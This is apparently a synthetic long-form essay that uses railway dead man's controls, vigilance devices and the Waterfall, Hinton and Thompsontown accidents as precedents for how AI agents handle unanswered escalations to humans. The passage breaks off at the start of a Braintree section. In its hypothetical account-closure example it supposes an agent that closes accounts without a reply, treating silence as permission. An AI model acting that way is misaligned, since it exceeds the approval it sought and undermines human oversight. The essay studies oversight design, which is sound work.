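# Dead man's switches and railway vigilance controls as precedents for unanswered agent escalations

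## How the railway devices work, and the question an unanswered agent request raises

A dead man's switch puts a machine into a safer state when its operator stops responding. Railways have fitted these switches to electric trains since the early 1900s. They later added a second kind of device, which checks at intervals that the driver can still react. Both stop the train when the driver does not give the expected response.

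Designers of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, now face a related problem. Partway through a task, an agent may ask a human for a decision and get no reply. Something then happens by default, whether or not anyone chose that default carefully. Railways have used similar defaults for over a century, and accident investigators have recorded in some detail how they fail.

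### Why trains needed automatic stopping

A steam locomotive needed two people, a driver and a fireman who fed the boiler. If the driver collapsed, the fireman could usually stop the train. Electric trains had no boiler to feed, so railways no longer needed the fireman, and the driver worked alone in the cab. *What is the dead man's handle?*, from How It Works, traces the device to this change.

In July 1900, William B. Potter of Schenectady, New York, applied for a patent, listed on Google Patents as *Electric controller*, and assigned it to General Electric. He wrote that with the controllers then in ordinary use, an injury to the motorman or a temporary disability could let a train "run wild with serious results". His controller cut the power whenever the motorman's hand left the handle and kept it off until he returned the handle to the off position. Potter presented his design, patented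 in January 1902, as an improvement on one that F. Case had patented in August 1900. One improvement was that the motorman no longer had to wind up a spring every time he turned the handle, as earlier designs required.

London's Metropolitan District Railway fitted a dead man's handle to two of its trains in 1903, and by 1908 the device was standard on the London Underground. New York's subway had it from the start.

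### The dead man's control

A dead man's control is a pedal or handle that the driver must hold continuously. Releasing it applies the brakes. Potter's version only cut the power, which leaves a train coasting. The Interborough Rapid Transit Company's *Electrical and Automatic Air Brake Equipment Instructions* (1904), a manual for New York motormen, describes how the subway's version worked.

The motorman pressed down a button on top of the controller handle, set a separate lever to forward, swung the handle over, and kept the button down for as long as the train ran. His hand on the button kept an electrical switch and an air valve beneath it closed. When he let go, springs opened both. The switch cut the current to the motors on every car. The valve let air escape from the train pipe, which ran the length of the train, and the fall in pressure applied the brakes on all the cars.

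The air brakes themselves provided much of the protection. Each car carried its own reservoir of compressed air, and a drop in the train pipe's pressure, from any cause, sent that air to the brake cylinders. A burst hose therefore stopped the train just as a released button did. The design protected only against faults that let air out. If somebody wrongly closed one of the shut-off cocks at the ends of the cars, the fall in pressure could not reach the cars beyond it, and their brakes stayed off.

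The company also allowed motormen to switch part of this off. If the air valve leaked, the motorman was to break a seal, shut the valve out of the system and report it promptly. A provision like this is hard to avoid, since a device that stops trains will also stop them when it is faulty.

The principle is still in use in New York, where the operator holds down a metal arm with several pounds of force. Newman (2010) reported that it worked at a station in Queens on the morning of April 28, 2010.

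The control continuously tests for pressure on a button, so it reacts the moment the driver's hand comes off. Its weakness is that other things can press the button too. On a Saturday evening in August 1926, an electric train ran at full speed into a goods train at Manors station, Newcastle. Police searching the wrecked cab found no driver. The controller was at full power, and two handkerchiefs, one knotted over the other, held its button down. The driver, William Skinner, had apparently leaned out of the moving train and struck the columns of a bridge. A sergeant found his body more than a mile back along the line. Heaton History Group's *Dead Man’s Handle* (2015) tells the story with a novelist's freedom, but lists the official accident report and newspaper accounts among its sources.

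Two of the 150 or so passengers had leg injuries, and the rest walked away more or less unhurt, although the first carriage had come to rest against a parapet some 60 feet above the street. Nobody could ask Skinner why he had tied the button down, but Heaton History Group infers that it was a habit, because holding the button became tiresome. The power stayed on because the button was down, so the device had not malfunctioned.

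### The vigilance device

A vigilance device is a timer that applies the brakes unless the driver does something within a set period. Any input that the device accepts as a response, and that restarts the timer, is a reset. Steady pressure is no use here, because the device requires a change. Its cycle has four stages:

1. The timer runs while the driver drives, and any reset sends it back to the beginning.
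2. If no reset arrives in time, a light comes on or starts to flash.
3. If the driver does not respond to the light, a bell, buzzer or horn sounds.
4. If there is still no response after a few more seconds, the device brings the train to a stop, which American railways call a penalty brake application.

The two warnings help distinguish a driver who has nothing to do from one who is unresponsive, which the dead man's control cannot do. A driver on a long straight stretch may have no reason to touch anything for a minute, so his inactivity means very little. Inactivity through a flashing light and then a buzzer means a good deal more, and the device acts only then.

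Countries differ over what counts as a reset. The usual British device has a pedal that the driver must release and press again. The German one, the Sifa, has a pedal or button that the driver holds and briefly releases at intervals. The American device, the alerter, also accepts the ordinary movements of driving. Canadians call their vigilance device a reset safety control. For American freight locomotives, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) lists movements of six controls: the throttle, the dynamic brake handle, the horn, the bell, the automatic brake valve, and the handle that releases the locomotive's own brakes. At least three of these must work as resets at any time, along with a manual reset. On locomotives that entered service from June 2013 onward, the warning light must come on at least five seconds before the warning sound. The permitted interval between resets shortens as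 the train's speed rises. FindLaw's copy of the regulation, last updated in January 2025, has the same wording.

The American approach is easier on a busy driver, who may never see the light. But it also counts more actions as a response, and each added action is another way to restart the timer without thinking about the train.

Even a device that works perfectly allows a delay before it stops the train. Mok (2024), in *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway*, puts the British delay at 60 seconds of inactivity plus about 5 seconds for the driver to respond. (The timings vary within the paper, which elsewhere describes an alarm that flashes after 20 seconds.) At 125 miles an hour, a common top speed on British main lines, a train covers about 3.6 kilometres in those 65 seconds, before the brakes begin to act. According to Mok, the device first applies the full service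 brake, then the emergency brake if that fails, and sends a radio message to the signalling centre, so someone else learns that the driver has stopped responding.

The device is needed because the engineer has no second person in the cab, so if it breaks down during a journey, the railway brings a second person back. On American passenger trains, a rule reproduced by CustomsMobile requires either a second qualified person to ride in the cab or the engineer to stay in constant communication with another crew member until the next terminal.

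### Presence, movement and attention

A device in the cab might detect that a body is present, that a person can move, or that a person is attending to the task. The first two can be true without the third. A dead driver is still present, and a drowsy one can still move. A driver who is wide awake but reading a newspaper meets both conditions and, like the other two, can't be relied on to respond to the next red signal.

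Mok gives a finer scale with five levels, derived from a 2002 study by Whitlock. A driver at the lowest level is asleep, incapacitated or dead. A driver at the second is awake but not sufficiently alert, and one at the third is alert but not attending to the train. A driver at the fourth is attending but handling too many tasks at once, and one at the fifth is attending properly. Neither railway design can tell the upper four levels apart, because a driver at any of them can hold a handle and press a pedal.

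A dead man's control detects the driver's presence, but imperfectly, because a knotted handkerchief can hold it in place. A vigilance device detects movement, such as releasing a button and pressing it again. A handkerchief can't do that, so the device would have stopped Skinner's train, given enough track. The table describes each design separately.

| What happens in the cab | Dead man's control | Vigilance device |
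|---|---|---|
| The driver collapses and lets go | Brakes at once | Brakes when the cycle runs out |
| The driver collapses with his weight on the pedal | Train runs on | Brakes when the cycle runs out |
| The driver ties the control down and leaves the cab | Train runs on | Brakes when the cycle runs out |
| A drowsy driver keeps responding from habit | Train runs on | Train runs on |
| An alert driver responds while looking at a phone | Train runs on | Train runs on |

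Even movement is weaker evidence of attention than it looks. The Federal Railroad Administration, the American regulator, defined an alerter in its 2012 rule as a device to promote "continuous, active locomotive engineer attentiveness", but the device measures the movement of a lever or button. The same document cited a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American rail accidents, that an engineer could have cancelled an alerter by reflex while asleep. The board has also found, as ISHN reported, that an alerter's timer accepts inputs that do not necessarily show a crew member's continuing engagement.

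A person defeats a device by making it register a response that no attentive person gave. Skinner did this deliberately with his handkerchiefs, while an engineer who hits a reset button while asleep does it unknowingly.

### When an agent gets no reply

Suppose a firm assigns an agent to close dormant customer accounts. At 6:40 p.m., the agent reaches 300 accounts that nobody has logged into for two years but that each show a payment last month. Its instructions don't cover this case, so it messages the manager to ask whether to close the accounts or keep them.

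That message is an escalation, meaning a request from an agent to a human for a decision, approval or missing information. The manager has gone home, and the software stops waiting for her reply after thirty minutes. That moment is the timeout, and what the agent or its software does next is the fallback. It might leave the 300 accounts alone and finish the others, halt the whole job, try a second person, or close the accounts on the assumption that the manager would have objected if she disagreed.

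A system fails closed if it treats silence as a refusal, and fails open if it treats silence as permission. An agent that got no answer and closed the 300 accounts anyway would be failing open. Both railway devices fail closed, because a driver who gives no accepted response loses permission to keep the train moving. This is easy to defend on a railway, where a standing train is usually safer than a moving one with nobody in charge of it.

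The effect of stopping is less clear with the accounts. Refusing permission for the next step halts the agent but does not undo its earlier steps. If it has already suspended the nightly billing run, billing stays suspended until somebody notices.

The manager's silence is also harder to interpret than a train driver's. The driver is on duty, in the cab, within reach of the pedal, and has just heard a buzzer, so if he does nothing, something is probably wrong with him. The manager may be at dinner, may not have seen the message, or may have seen it and assumed it could wait until morning. Even a reply wouldn't prove that she had considered the request, because people can approve a request without reading it, much as a drowsy driver can press a pedal.

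An unanswered agent request raises two questions. The first is how the system should interpret silence, given who was supposed to answer and how long they had. The second is what should follow once the system has acted on that interpretation: who finds out, what state the fallback has left things in, and what has to happen before work restarts.

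## Waterfall, 2003: a pedal held down by an unconscious driver

If a driver collapses with his weight on the pedal of a dead man's control, the train keeps running. This probably happened south of Sydney on January 31, 2003, when a passenger train overturned at almost twice the speed limit and seven people died. The accident is named after Waterfall, the last station where the train stopped. *Waterfall*, the NSW Ministry of Transport's official account, gives measurements of the pedal and traces 14 years of correspondence about its faults.

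### The last 88 seconds

The train was a four-car Tangara, a double-deck electric type that State Rail, the New South Wales passenger operator, had run since 1988. It left Sydney for Port Kembla at 6:24 a.m., with the driver in the front cab and a guard in the rear. It left Waterfall on time at 7:12:51 with 47 passengers aboard.

The driver left the platform at medium power, which was normal because the limit there was 40 km/h. A few hundred metres on, near some crossovers, he went to full power. A driver would normally have shut the power off soon afterwards, coasted down the hill and braked for a left-hand curve with a limit of 60. This train stayed at full power and entered the curve at about 117 km/h. The limit left a large safety margin, since a Tangara like this one could probably have taken the curve at up to 110 without tipping over. All four cars rolled onto the opposite track and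 hit the posts that carried the overhead wires, and the first two also struck a rock cutting. The crash killed the driver and six passengers and injured the guard and the other 41 passengers.

These figures are reconstructions because the train's two data recorders were switched off. State Rail had not finished commissioning them. Investigators worked out the speed from signalling records, which showed when the train had entered each section of track, and from acceleration tests with a similar train. They estimated that the train was travelling at between 114 and 120 km/h at the curve.

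The driver's collapse is also an inference, but it is well supported. He was 53, and the pathologist found one of his main coronary arteries up to 90 percent blocked. The pathologist agreed that if the man had collapsed in the street, his heart would have been the likely cause of death. Investigators found none of his blood in the cab and little around his body, so his circulation may have stopped before the impact. They also considered fatigue, since he was on his second early-morning shift after five weeks' leave and brief involuntary sleep was possible. They found the medical evidence more convincing, but the pedal had the same weakness in either case, because the weight of a sleeping driver's legs could also hold it down.

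### Why a resting leg could hold the pedal

A Tangara driver could keep the brakes off with the foot pedal or by twisting and holding the T-shaped handle of the power controller. The brakes came on only when he was using neither.

The train could run only while the pedal was in a middle position. Too little or too much pressure moved it out of that position, which cut the power and applied the emergency brakes. The upper limit presumably offered some protection against a driver who slumped heavily onto the pedal, but none against a driver whose legs stayed where they were.

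After the accident, investigators measured the pedal from the wrecked train and those of five other Tangaras. Setting the pedal took between 83.8 and 95.6 newtons, roughly the weight of 8.5 to 9.7 kilograms. Once set, it did not release until the force fell to between 39.4 and 54.4 newtons, or about 4 to 5.5 kilograms, so holding it took only about half the force needed to set it. An engineering drawing for some of the earlier cars gave a minimum force of 73 newtons for setting the pedal, but nobody had specified a minimum force for its release.

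A conscious driver sets the pedal with his muscles. When he passes out, his muscles relax, leaving only the resting weight of his legs on the pedal. The pedal protects the train only if that weight is less than the force needed to keep it set. The lower leg and foot make up roughly 6 percent of a person's mass. The driver weighed about 118 kilograms, so each of his lower legs, including the foot, would have weighed about 7 kilograms and exerted a force of about 70 newtons. That is too little to set the pedal but more than enough to keep it set. The seat and floor carry some of the weight, and how much reaches the pedal depends on posture, so the investigators needed to test this with real people.

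The testers used State Rail's driving simulator and three police volunteers, chosen only because they matched the driver's height and weight. The volunteers pretended to be asleep or unconscious while two cameras filmed them. A person weighing more than 110 kilograms held the pedal down by leg weight alone when both feet were on it and pushed forward to the wall of the foot well. One foot was enough if the volunteer crossed his legs and rested the foot well forward, although someone 184 centimetres tall had to move the seat back to do this comfortably. Knees wedged under the desk or feet caught under a heater just above the pedal also held it down. A limp hand could keep the twist handle turned, but the testers could not repeat that result reliably.

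The investigators repeated some of these trials in the unused cab of a moving Tangara and got matching results. The tests don't establish 110 kilograms as a threshold, because all three simulator volunteers had the driver's build. They show that a heavy driver could hold the pedal down without meaning to, but they don't rule out that a lighter one could too. The ATSB, Australia's federal transport investigator, gave no weight threshold when it discussed foot pedals in a separate investigation. It wrote that in certain circumstances the weight of the lower leg alone can keep a pedal at the correct pressure, whether or not the driver is incapacitated.

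The dead man's equipment from the wrecked train passed its functional tests after the accident. Before the accident, drivers had checked its basic operation every day, and every 90 days an engineer had pressed the pedal down until an indicator light came on. These checks showed that the pedal responded to a foot, but the maintenance schedule did not include a test of whether it would release under the limp foot of an unconscious driver.

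### Fourteen years of warnings

State Rail first heard about the problem in November 1988, the year the Tangara entered service. An instructor in its training unit wrote to the Tangara project manager that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring" if the feet rested well forward on the pedal. The instructor added that jamming the feet under the heater also held the pedal down.

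Two years of letters followed. In December 1990 the manufacturer, Goninan, replied that it could not reproduce the effect. In March 1991, after State Rail wrote again, the company accepted that leg weight alone could in theory hold the pedal, but said the driver would have to weigh more than 115 kilograms.

That reply identified the drivers for whom the pedal might not work, and State Rail could have found them because its doctors weighed drivers. In May 2001 one of these doctors recorded the Waterfall driver's weight as 116 kilograms and passed him as fit. State Rail's medical rules also relied on the pedal, suggesting that a driver with diagnosed heart disease might carry on driving if the train had a dead man's device. Heavy people are more prone to heart disease, so the rules relied on the pedal for some of the drivers it was least likely to protect.

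The World Socialist Web Site (2003) reported the testimony of a consultant named Anderson, who had examined the brakes of a similar train in 1992 and concluded that the weight of a limp leg could hold down its pedal. He said he had raised the same concern about the Tangaras in 1994 and 1999 and recommended a vigilance device. A steering committee rejected this, insisting that the train's motion would shake an unconscious driver's foot off the pedal. The trials on a moving Tangara later counted against that argument.

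The site is a partisan critic of the state government, but the official investigation found much the same history. In the 12 years before the accident, people inside and outside State Rail documented the pedal's defects in many letters and papers, including risk assessments and studies of adding a vigilance device. The only change to the system that investigators could find from that period was that State Rail had altered the direction in which the handle twisted, to protect drivers' health.

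Many people knew about the problem with the pedal, but it went unfixed, partly because nobody clearly had the job of fixing it. Under its own safety rules, State Rail was supposed to keep a register of hazards and review it periodically, but the investigators found no evidence that one existed. Five days after the accident, a driver reported that he could override the pedal by wedging his foot under the heater. The instructor had described exactly this in 1988, yet State Rail treated it as new in all its papers on the driver's report.

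Goninan's solicitors argued that nobody can design a dead man's pedal without limitations, and that State Rail's specification had not asked for such a pedal. The first point is largely right. If a driver can comfortably hold a pedal down for hours, some unconscious drivers' legs will be heavy enough to hold it down too. But the designers could have reduced the number of such drivers by choosing a higher release force, although this would have made the pedal more tiring to use. Tangara drivers were already complaining of injuries similar to repetitive strain injury, so a stiffer pedal might also have given them more reason to defeat it.

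### Flag sticks

Some drivers were already defeating the pedal. Each cab carried red signalling flags on wooden sticks, and some drivers told the investigators, directly or indirectly, that colleagues wedged a stick between the desk and the pedal. At the right angle, the stick held the pedal in the middle position, so the driver could move his legs.

The investigators looked under the desk in the rear cab of the wrecked train and found marks that fitted a flag stick. They examined a random sample of 29 other Tangara cars and found similar marks in every one, consistent with somebody repeatedly inserting and removing a round wooden peg. In eight of the cars, someone had stuck a gum-like substance in the upper part of the foot well, apparently to stop the stick from slipping. In one, the gum showed the recent imprint of a pole. The investigators also heard of drivers defeating the twist handle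 with elastic bands and weighted objects such as bags.

Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks by using a flag stick to hold the pedal while they worked on a train. The investigators thought this could not explain the gum or the extent of the marks, and that drivers had more likely defeated the pedal deliberately. The marks are a poor guide to how many drivers did this, because drivers move from train to train, and a modest number who did it habitually could have marked the whole fleet over 14 years.

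A steady force on the pedal kept the brakes off, whether it came from a driver's muscles, his unconscious body or a piece of wood. The sticks therefore had the same effect as the Waterfall driver's legs, although nothing suggests that he ever used one. North American crews got the same result by putting weights on their pedals. No supervisor in Sydney had reported the use of sticks, although anyone who looked under the desks could have seen the marks.

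### Whether a vigilance device would have stopped the train

A stick or a resting leg cannot satisfy a vigilance device. State Rail already had these devices on several other types of train, including its recently modified double-deck intercity fleet, but not on the Tangaras.

A vigilance control would have saved this train only if it had acted quickly enough. The driver's last action was probably the move to full power. About 68 seconds later the train passed a signal near the curve, and it overturned almost immediately afterwards. In that time the device would have had to run through its whole cycle of waiting, light and buzzer, and the brakes would then have had to slow the train to below 110 km/h. A device with the British timing, about 65 seconds in all, would have started braking some three seconds before the signal, which might well have been too late.

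The intercity trains had a faster kind of vigilance control. The driver's ordinary control movements also reset it, and its cycle shortened as speed rose. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport, only devices of this kind could complete the cycle in under 60 seconds. Peter McInerney's separate Special Commission of Inquiry commissioned a study of how such a device would have behaved given the speed and timing on the day. The study concluded that the device would have prevented the accident. The ministry's own analysis was slightly more cautious and concluded that it could have. Such a device could have been enough largely because slowing the train by 10 km/h would have taken it below the overturning speed, although still far above the limit.

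The investigators could not tell whether the driver moved the handle to full power before he became incapacitated or while it was happening. If he pushed it over as he collapsed, a device that accepts control movements as responses would have restarted its timer. The study's conclusion holds either way, because the 68 seconds run from that movement. But a second involuntary movement half a minute later could have restarted the timer again, leaving too little time for the brakes to work.

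The investigators also warned against treating vigilance devices as a complete substitute or backup for a dead man's control. On another stretch of track, or with a faster train, the conditions for overturning could develop in less time than the device's shortest cycle. The ATSB thought vigilance devices might be less effective on a busy city network because of the dense traffic and the driver's workload. Both objections are reasons to keep a control that reacts at once when the driver lets go, but they don't justify relying on that control alone, because it may never react if an unconscious driver holds it down.

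### Why the guard did not act

The guard in the rear cab was State Rail's second defence against a driver's collapse. He had an intercom, a bell to signal the driver and a valve that would apply the emergency brakes. The crew had tested the valve before leaving Sydney. State Rail told trainee guards in their workbook that a guard must be ready to stop the train immediately in an emergency. The guard at Waterfall never opened the valve or tried to contact the driver.

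The guard had little to alert him. No instrument warned him of excessive speed, and fast rides were not unusual. For the previous 15 minutes the train had been running on track with limits of up to 115 km/h. Speeding was also common on the stretch beyond Waterfall. Between January 24 and 31, 77 of the 209 trains that used it averaged more than 69 km/h, the highest average possible there without breaking the limits, and one averaged 89 km/h. The guard had also worked with this driver before and would have known him to be cautious.

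He told the inquiry that he realised something was wrong only when the train did not brake where drivers usually did, at about the far end of a deep cutting. His first clear sign of trouble was therefore that an expected event had not happened, and it came when the train was almost at the curve.

Custom would have slowed the guard further, because drivers generally expected a guard to try the intercom or the bell before using the emergency valve. He would have had to call a driver who could not answer and then decide how long to wait. Some junior guards were reluctant to challenge a driver about anything, and a crew could complete a whole journey without speaking or even knowing who was in the other cab. *The Waterfall train accident* (McIntosh and Edkins, 2007) includes the working culture of drivers and guards among the causes, along with the design of the pedal.

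The guard was probably very tired as well. This was his fifth shift in a row, and the rostering software gave him a fatigue score of 90.8. That was below 100, the score at which State Rail took action, but it implied more than double the fatigue of an average working week. His lawyers argued that he had probably fallen asleep for a moment, which he denied.

Opinions differ on how far to blame the guard. McInerney's interim report, as Railway Gazette summarised it, found that he should have realised something was wrong and applied the brake. The ministry emphasised his training, which had never covered how to recognise a speeding train or respond to one. The ministry's view seems fairer, because State Rail had counted him as a safeguard against the driver's collapse but had not given him an alarm, practice, or clear permission to act before the driver answered.

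### After the crash

The driver's silence was misread again after the train crashed. At 7:16 the rail control centre learned that the overhead power had failed near Waterfall. At 7:17 it called the driver and got no answer, and a minute later it heard of a possible track fault. The NSW Ministry of Transport judged that this was enough to raise the alarm. But the controllers had no criteria for declaring an emergency and were reluctant to accept that there was one until somebody at the site confirmed it. While passengers were climbing out of the wreckage, the electrical control centre made five attempts before 7:30, one of them automatic, to restore power to the fallen wires. The police first heard of the crash from a passenger, who phoned them at 7:20.

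The signals worked much better because they did not depend on anyone's interpretation. The wreck disturbed the electrical circuit that detects trains on the opposite track, and the signals on that track went to stop. One of them halted an oncoming train with about 800 passengers roughly four kilometres away. The signaller at Waterfall station saw the same circuit showing that the track was occupied, but he knew no train should be there and at first assumed the equipment was faulty.

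### What the state fitted afterwards

The ministry recommended that operators make sure nothing in the cab could hold a safety device down, and that State Rail urgently fix the pedal for drivers over 110 kilograms. It also wanted research into tamper-proof ways to monitor drivers' alertness continuously. RailCorp, State Rail's successor, dismissed two senior managers after McInerney's interim report, according to Railway Gazette.

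McInerney's final report, in January 2005, called for every train to have at least two independent engineering defences against a driver's incapacitation. The government's reply appears in *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018), published by ONRSR, Australia's national rail safety regulator. The government said that all RailCorp passenger trains except one older class already had at least two defences from among dead man's controls, vigilance devices and train stops. On the older class, the guard would ride with the driver until replacements arrived. The reply did not specify which trains had which defences.

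A train stop is a trackside device that applies the brakes when a train passes a red signal, and at Waterfall the signals ahead of the train were clear. A Tangara with a dead man's pedal and train stops would have met the requirement for two defences, but neither would have applied the brakes that morning. The Australian Rail Track Corporation's *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005), which covered trains on that company's New South Wales track, listed this pair as one acceptable type of system. Another type added a vigilance device, which could have made a difference at Waterfall.

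McInerney also recommended automatic train protection, which slows or stops a train that is going too fast. It doesn't need to detect whether the driver is conscious, so his weight on a pedal doesn't affect it. It takes much longer to install, because both the trains and the track need equipment. In 2016 the regulator accepted a simpler version than McInerney had recommended, due for completion in December 2019. By March 2020, according to ONRSR's *Waterfall SCOI Implementation Report 40* (2020), the expected date had moved to September 2022. The Tangaras, which should have had the equipment by June 2018, were also now due to get it in September 2022, more than 19 years after the accident.

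## Hinton, Thompsontown and Braintree: crews who disabled the device

No supervisor in Sydney had reported that drivers were wedging flag sticks against their pedals. In Canada in the 1980s, unions, managers and the federal regulator all knew that freight crews were disabling their pedals, but the practice continued for years.

### Hinton, 1986

On the morning of February 8, 1986, a westbound freight train in Alberta ran past a red signal at the end of a stretch of double track and hit a passenger train on the single track beyond. The collision, about 11 miles east of Hinton, killed 23 people and injured 71. Nobody on either train had braked, although the trains had been in plain view of each other for some seconds.

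The signals were working, but the freight train passed one to prepare to stop and then a red one. The engineer and trainman in the lead locomotive died, while the conductor, in the caboose at the rear, survived. Foisy (1986), the Alberta judge who led the inquiry, found in *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision* that all three were tired. The engineer had slept at most three and a half hours before the trip. He also had uncontrolled diabetes and untreated high blood pressure, so Foisy could not rule out a heart attack or stroke.

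The lead locomotive had a dead man's pedal. If the pedal came up, a whistle sounded, and six seconds later the brakes went on and the engine dropped to idle. None of this happened, so something probably held the pedal down until the impact. The inquiry could not establish whether it was the engineer's own foot, as at Waterfall, or a weight. People who had worked with the engineer said they did not know whether he usually blocked his pedal. The inquiry considered a blocked pedal possible, partly because the practice was so common and partly because the train had apparently been out of control for a long time.

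### What managers and the regulator knew

The evidence about crews in general was much firmer. Foisy wrote that crews "routinely disabled" these pedals, which they could do just by putting something heavy on them. A valve could also disconnect the pedal, and crews could break the seal that protected it. The seal was much like the one New York motormen were allowed to break in 1904.

Engineers told the inquiry that keeping a foot on the pedal for hours was uncomfortable. The inquiry partly accepted this, but noted that some engineers kept the pedal blocked for a whole trip and concluded that they wanted more than temporary relief. That inference is weak, because an engineer who finds the pedal uncomfortable all day has a reason to block it all day. Engineers didn't block the pedal when a supervisor was riding with them, which is a better sign that they knew they were doing wrong.

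Boredom probably contributed. Before the collision, the freight train climbed for about an hour and forty minutes at full throttle and roughly 20 miles an hour. The crew had almost nothing to do except look at track they had seen many times, in a cab that was hot, noisy and badly ventilated. On a stretch like that, holding down the pedal takes constant effort and brings the engineer no immediate benefit.

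In 1985, the year before the collision, federal inspectors checked the pedals on 5,341 locomotives. Crews or others had made the pedal inoperative on 750 of them, about one in seven. The inspectors also found 524 cases of a missing or broken seal on the valve. These figures may understate the practice, since a crew who saw an inspector coming could lift a weight off the pedal in a second. By the end of June 1986, nearly five months after the collision, the regulator had not raised the findings with the railways' operating managers. It had only sent a form to the maintenance staff at Canadian National (CN), which ran the freight train.

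Douglas Fletcher, CN's senior vice-president of operations, testified that he had personally known for a number of years that crews were disabling the device. The company had tried what he called a "hardnosed supervision approach". It had also reduced the tension on the pedal to a minimum, which made it more likely that an incapacitated driver's limp leg would hold the pedal down, as at Waterfall.

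The hard-nosed approach seems inconsistent with how CN disciplined people. According to Foisy, the company did not normally record a first offence, so it was doubtful that any offence would ever count as a second. Crew members earned their peers' respect by covering for one another. By September 1983 the Hinton engineer had 50 demerit points, and 60 meant dismissal. Managers caught him speeding the next August and put a letter of reprimand in his file instead of adding points. An official reviewed the statements of crews who had moved trains in the area on the morning of the collision and found 19 possible rule violations. Many had happened in front of other employees, who had not seemed concerned.

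### The better device was one locomotive back

CN already had a replacement for the pedal, the Canadian vigilance device called the reset safety control, which it had helped develop and began fitting in 1978. The engineer had between 20 and 127 seconds to make each reset, depending on the train's speed. After a missed reset, warnings ran for about 23 seconds before the brakes came on.

By 1985, CN had fitted it to 459 of its roughly 1,800 locomotives, or about 65 a year. At that rate, fitting the rest would have taken another 20 years.

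The freight train at Hinton had one of the 459, but it was the second locomotive, and a reset safety control only protects a train if it is in the cab where the engineer sits. Under an agreement with the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers, CN put a locomotive with a "comfort cab" in front whenever it had one. About a third of the fleet had these cabs. At Hinton, this put a locomotive with a pedal ahead of the one with the reset safety control, which had an ordinary cab.

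The agreement was reasonable, given what the other cabs were like. The failure was that nobody had connected it to the safety programme. About 600 of the 1,800 locomotives, or a third, had the comfort cabs that the agreement favoured, so if CN had fitted its first 459 devices to those, about three-quarters of them would have had one by 1985. CN could also have left the devices where they were and changed the order of the locomotives so that one with a device led. Foisy counted the lack of either policy among the causes of the collision, and the inquiry saw a strong possibility that a reset safety control on the lead locomotive would have prevented it.

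CN changed the order of its locomotives during the hearings. Those with the reset safety control would now go in front, and comfort cabs would lead only where that was compatible with this rule. The company expected 65 percent of its main-line through freights on centrally controlled single track to have the device in the lead locomotive by January 1987. It said that a year later it could put a locomotive with both the device and a comfort cab at the head of every train.

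### Why the conductor did not brake

The conductor had an emergency brake in the caboose. As the front of the train approached certain signals, a CN rule required him to radio the engineer or trainman, who had to tell him what the signal showed. If nobody answered, the conductor had to use the brake to stop the train immediately.

This was a vigilance check with a person in place of the timer. It was better than any of the devices in one respect, because a crew member had to look at the signal and name it, which is much harder to do out of habit than pressing a button. But the check protected the train only if the conductor responded to silence by braking.

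By his own account, he called repeatedly on one radio and then the other and got no reply. He did not brake. He testified that the train seemed to be within the speed limit and that he thought he had felt the brakes go on, so he believed the engineer had it under control. He wanted to try every other way of reaching the front first and would probably have used the brake "as a last resort", but once his calls on both radios had gone unanswered, he had no other way to try.

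The conductor had some time to act. At 63 miles an hour, the highest speed that CN's braking experts assumed, the locomotive would have taken almost two minutes to travel from the first signal to the last point at which emergency braking could still have stopped it short of the single track. He said he was still trying the second radio when the caboose passed that signal, and braking even then would have kept the train off the single track.

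The rule he was supposed to follow was also unclear. In June 1985, eight months before the collision, CN had added the words "when practicable" to both the duty to call and the duty to brake. CN's officers insisted that this changed nothing, and its own rules expert could not think of a situation in which a conductor could make the call but not apply the brake. The inquiry suspected that CN had made the change to prepare for running trains without cabooses. CN had not explained the change to its crews, and few of the conductors who testified were sure what the rule now required.

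Many crew members told the inquiry that they would have done as he did. Some were afraid that emergency braking could derail the train. Others seemed more worried about angering the engineer and having to explain the stop to the dispatcher and management. A conductor who braked because of a broken radio would have had to answer for it personally, while one who waited would have faced no consequences on any ordinary day. The guard at Waterfall faced a similar choice 17 years later with even less guidance, since no rule required him to brake when a call went unanswered.

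The inquiry concluded that the conductor had broken the rule if events happened as he described them, and that CN bore a significant share of the responsibility. It recommended deleting "when practicable" and leaving conductors no discretion.

### Thompsontown, 1988

Two years later, Conrail, a large American freight railway, had a similar collision. Shortly before 8 a.m. on January 14, 1988, one of its trains ran past a stop signal near Thompsontown, Pennsylvania, and hit another head-on. The engineer and brakeman of each train died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the crew at the front of the first train had fallen asleep.

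That locomotive also had a dead man's pedal. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter to Conrail, notes that a heavy object on the pedal was enough to defeat it. It cites a 1987 Federal Railroad Administration safety assessment of Conrail that called the practice widespread and "not uniformly discouraged". The letter contains no finding that anyone had put a weight on this pedal.

The pedal could have failed to detect a sleeping engineer even if nobody had disabled it. Donald Tepas, an expert on sleep and shift work, told the investigators that an engineer could easily hold the pedal down with his foot while asleep. The locomotive also had a second safeguard, a warning sound that the engineer acknowledged by pressing and releasing another pedal. After watching a demonstration, Tepas concluded that a sleeping engineer could do that too. He based this on the movement involved, not on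 an experiment with sleeping engineers, though German researchers did run experiments with drowsy drivers. The board accepted his conclusion and asked Conrail for a device that required more thought than a reflex.

The NTSB also criticized the pedal for keeping the engineer in his seat, where he could not walk about the cab or do anything else to relieve the monotony. He had gone on duty at 2:30 a.m. after perhaps two and a half hours of rest, some of it a nap, and someone that tired may need to stand up to stay awake. A pedal that stops him from standing makes him drowsier and gives him a sensible-sounding reason to put a weight on it. Once he does, the pedal no longer protects him if he falls asleep anyway.

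Conrail's supervision was unlikely to catch any of this. On the division where the collision happened, each road foreman, the supervisor who rides with engineers to check their work, oversaw an average of 43 engineers, compared with 20 on the neighbouring division. A supervisor had ridden with this engineer over the full route from Altoona to Harrisburg only once in three years. The division recorded one failure in 5,934 tests of whether crews obeyed one type of signal, a result the board did not find credible. In most tests, crews saw a signal to slow down but not the stop signal that should logically have followed, apparently because supervisors did not like stopping trains.

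The conductor, who was formally in charge, was riding alone in a trailing locomotive, as Conrail allowed. He could not see the signals in the leading cab or hear its warning, and he may well have been asleep himself.

### Braintree, 2015

The Boston operator was neither exhausted nor driving an old freight locomotive with a weighted pedal. He still disabled his control, for a much smaller reason than exhaustion.

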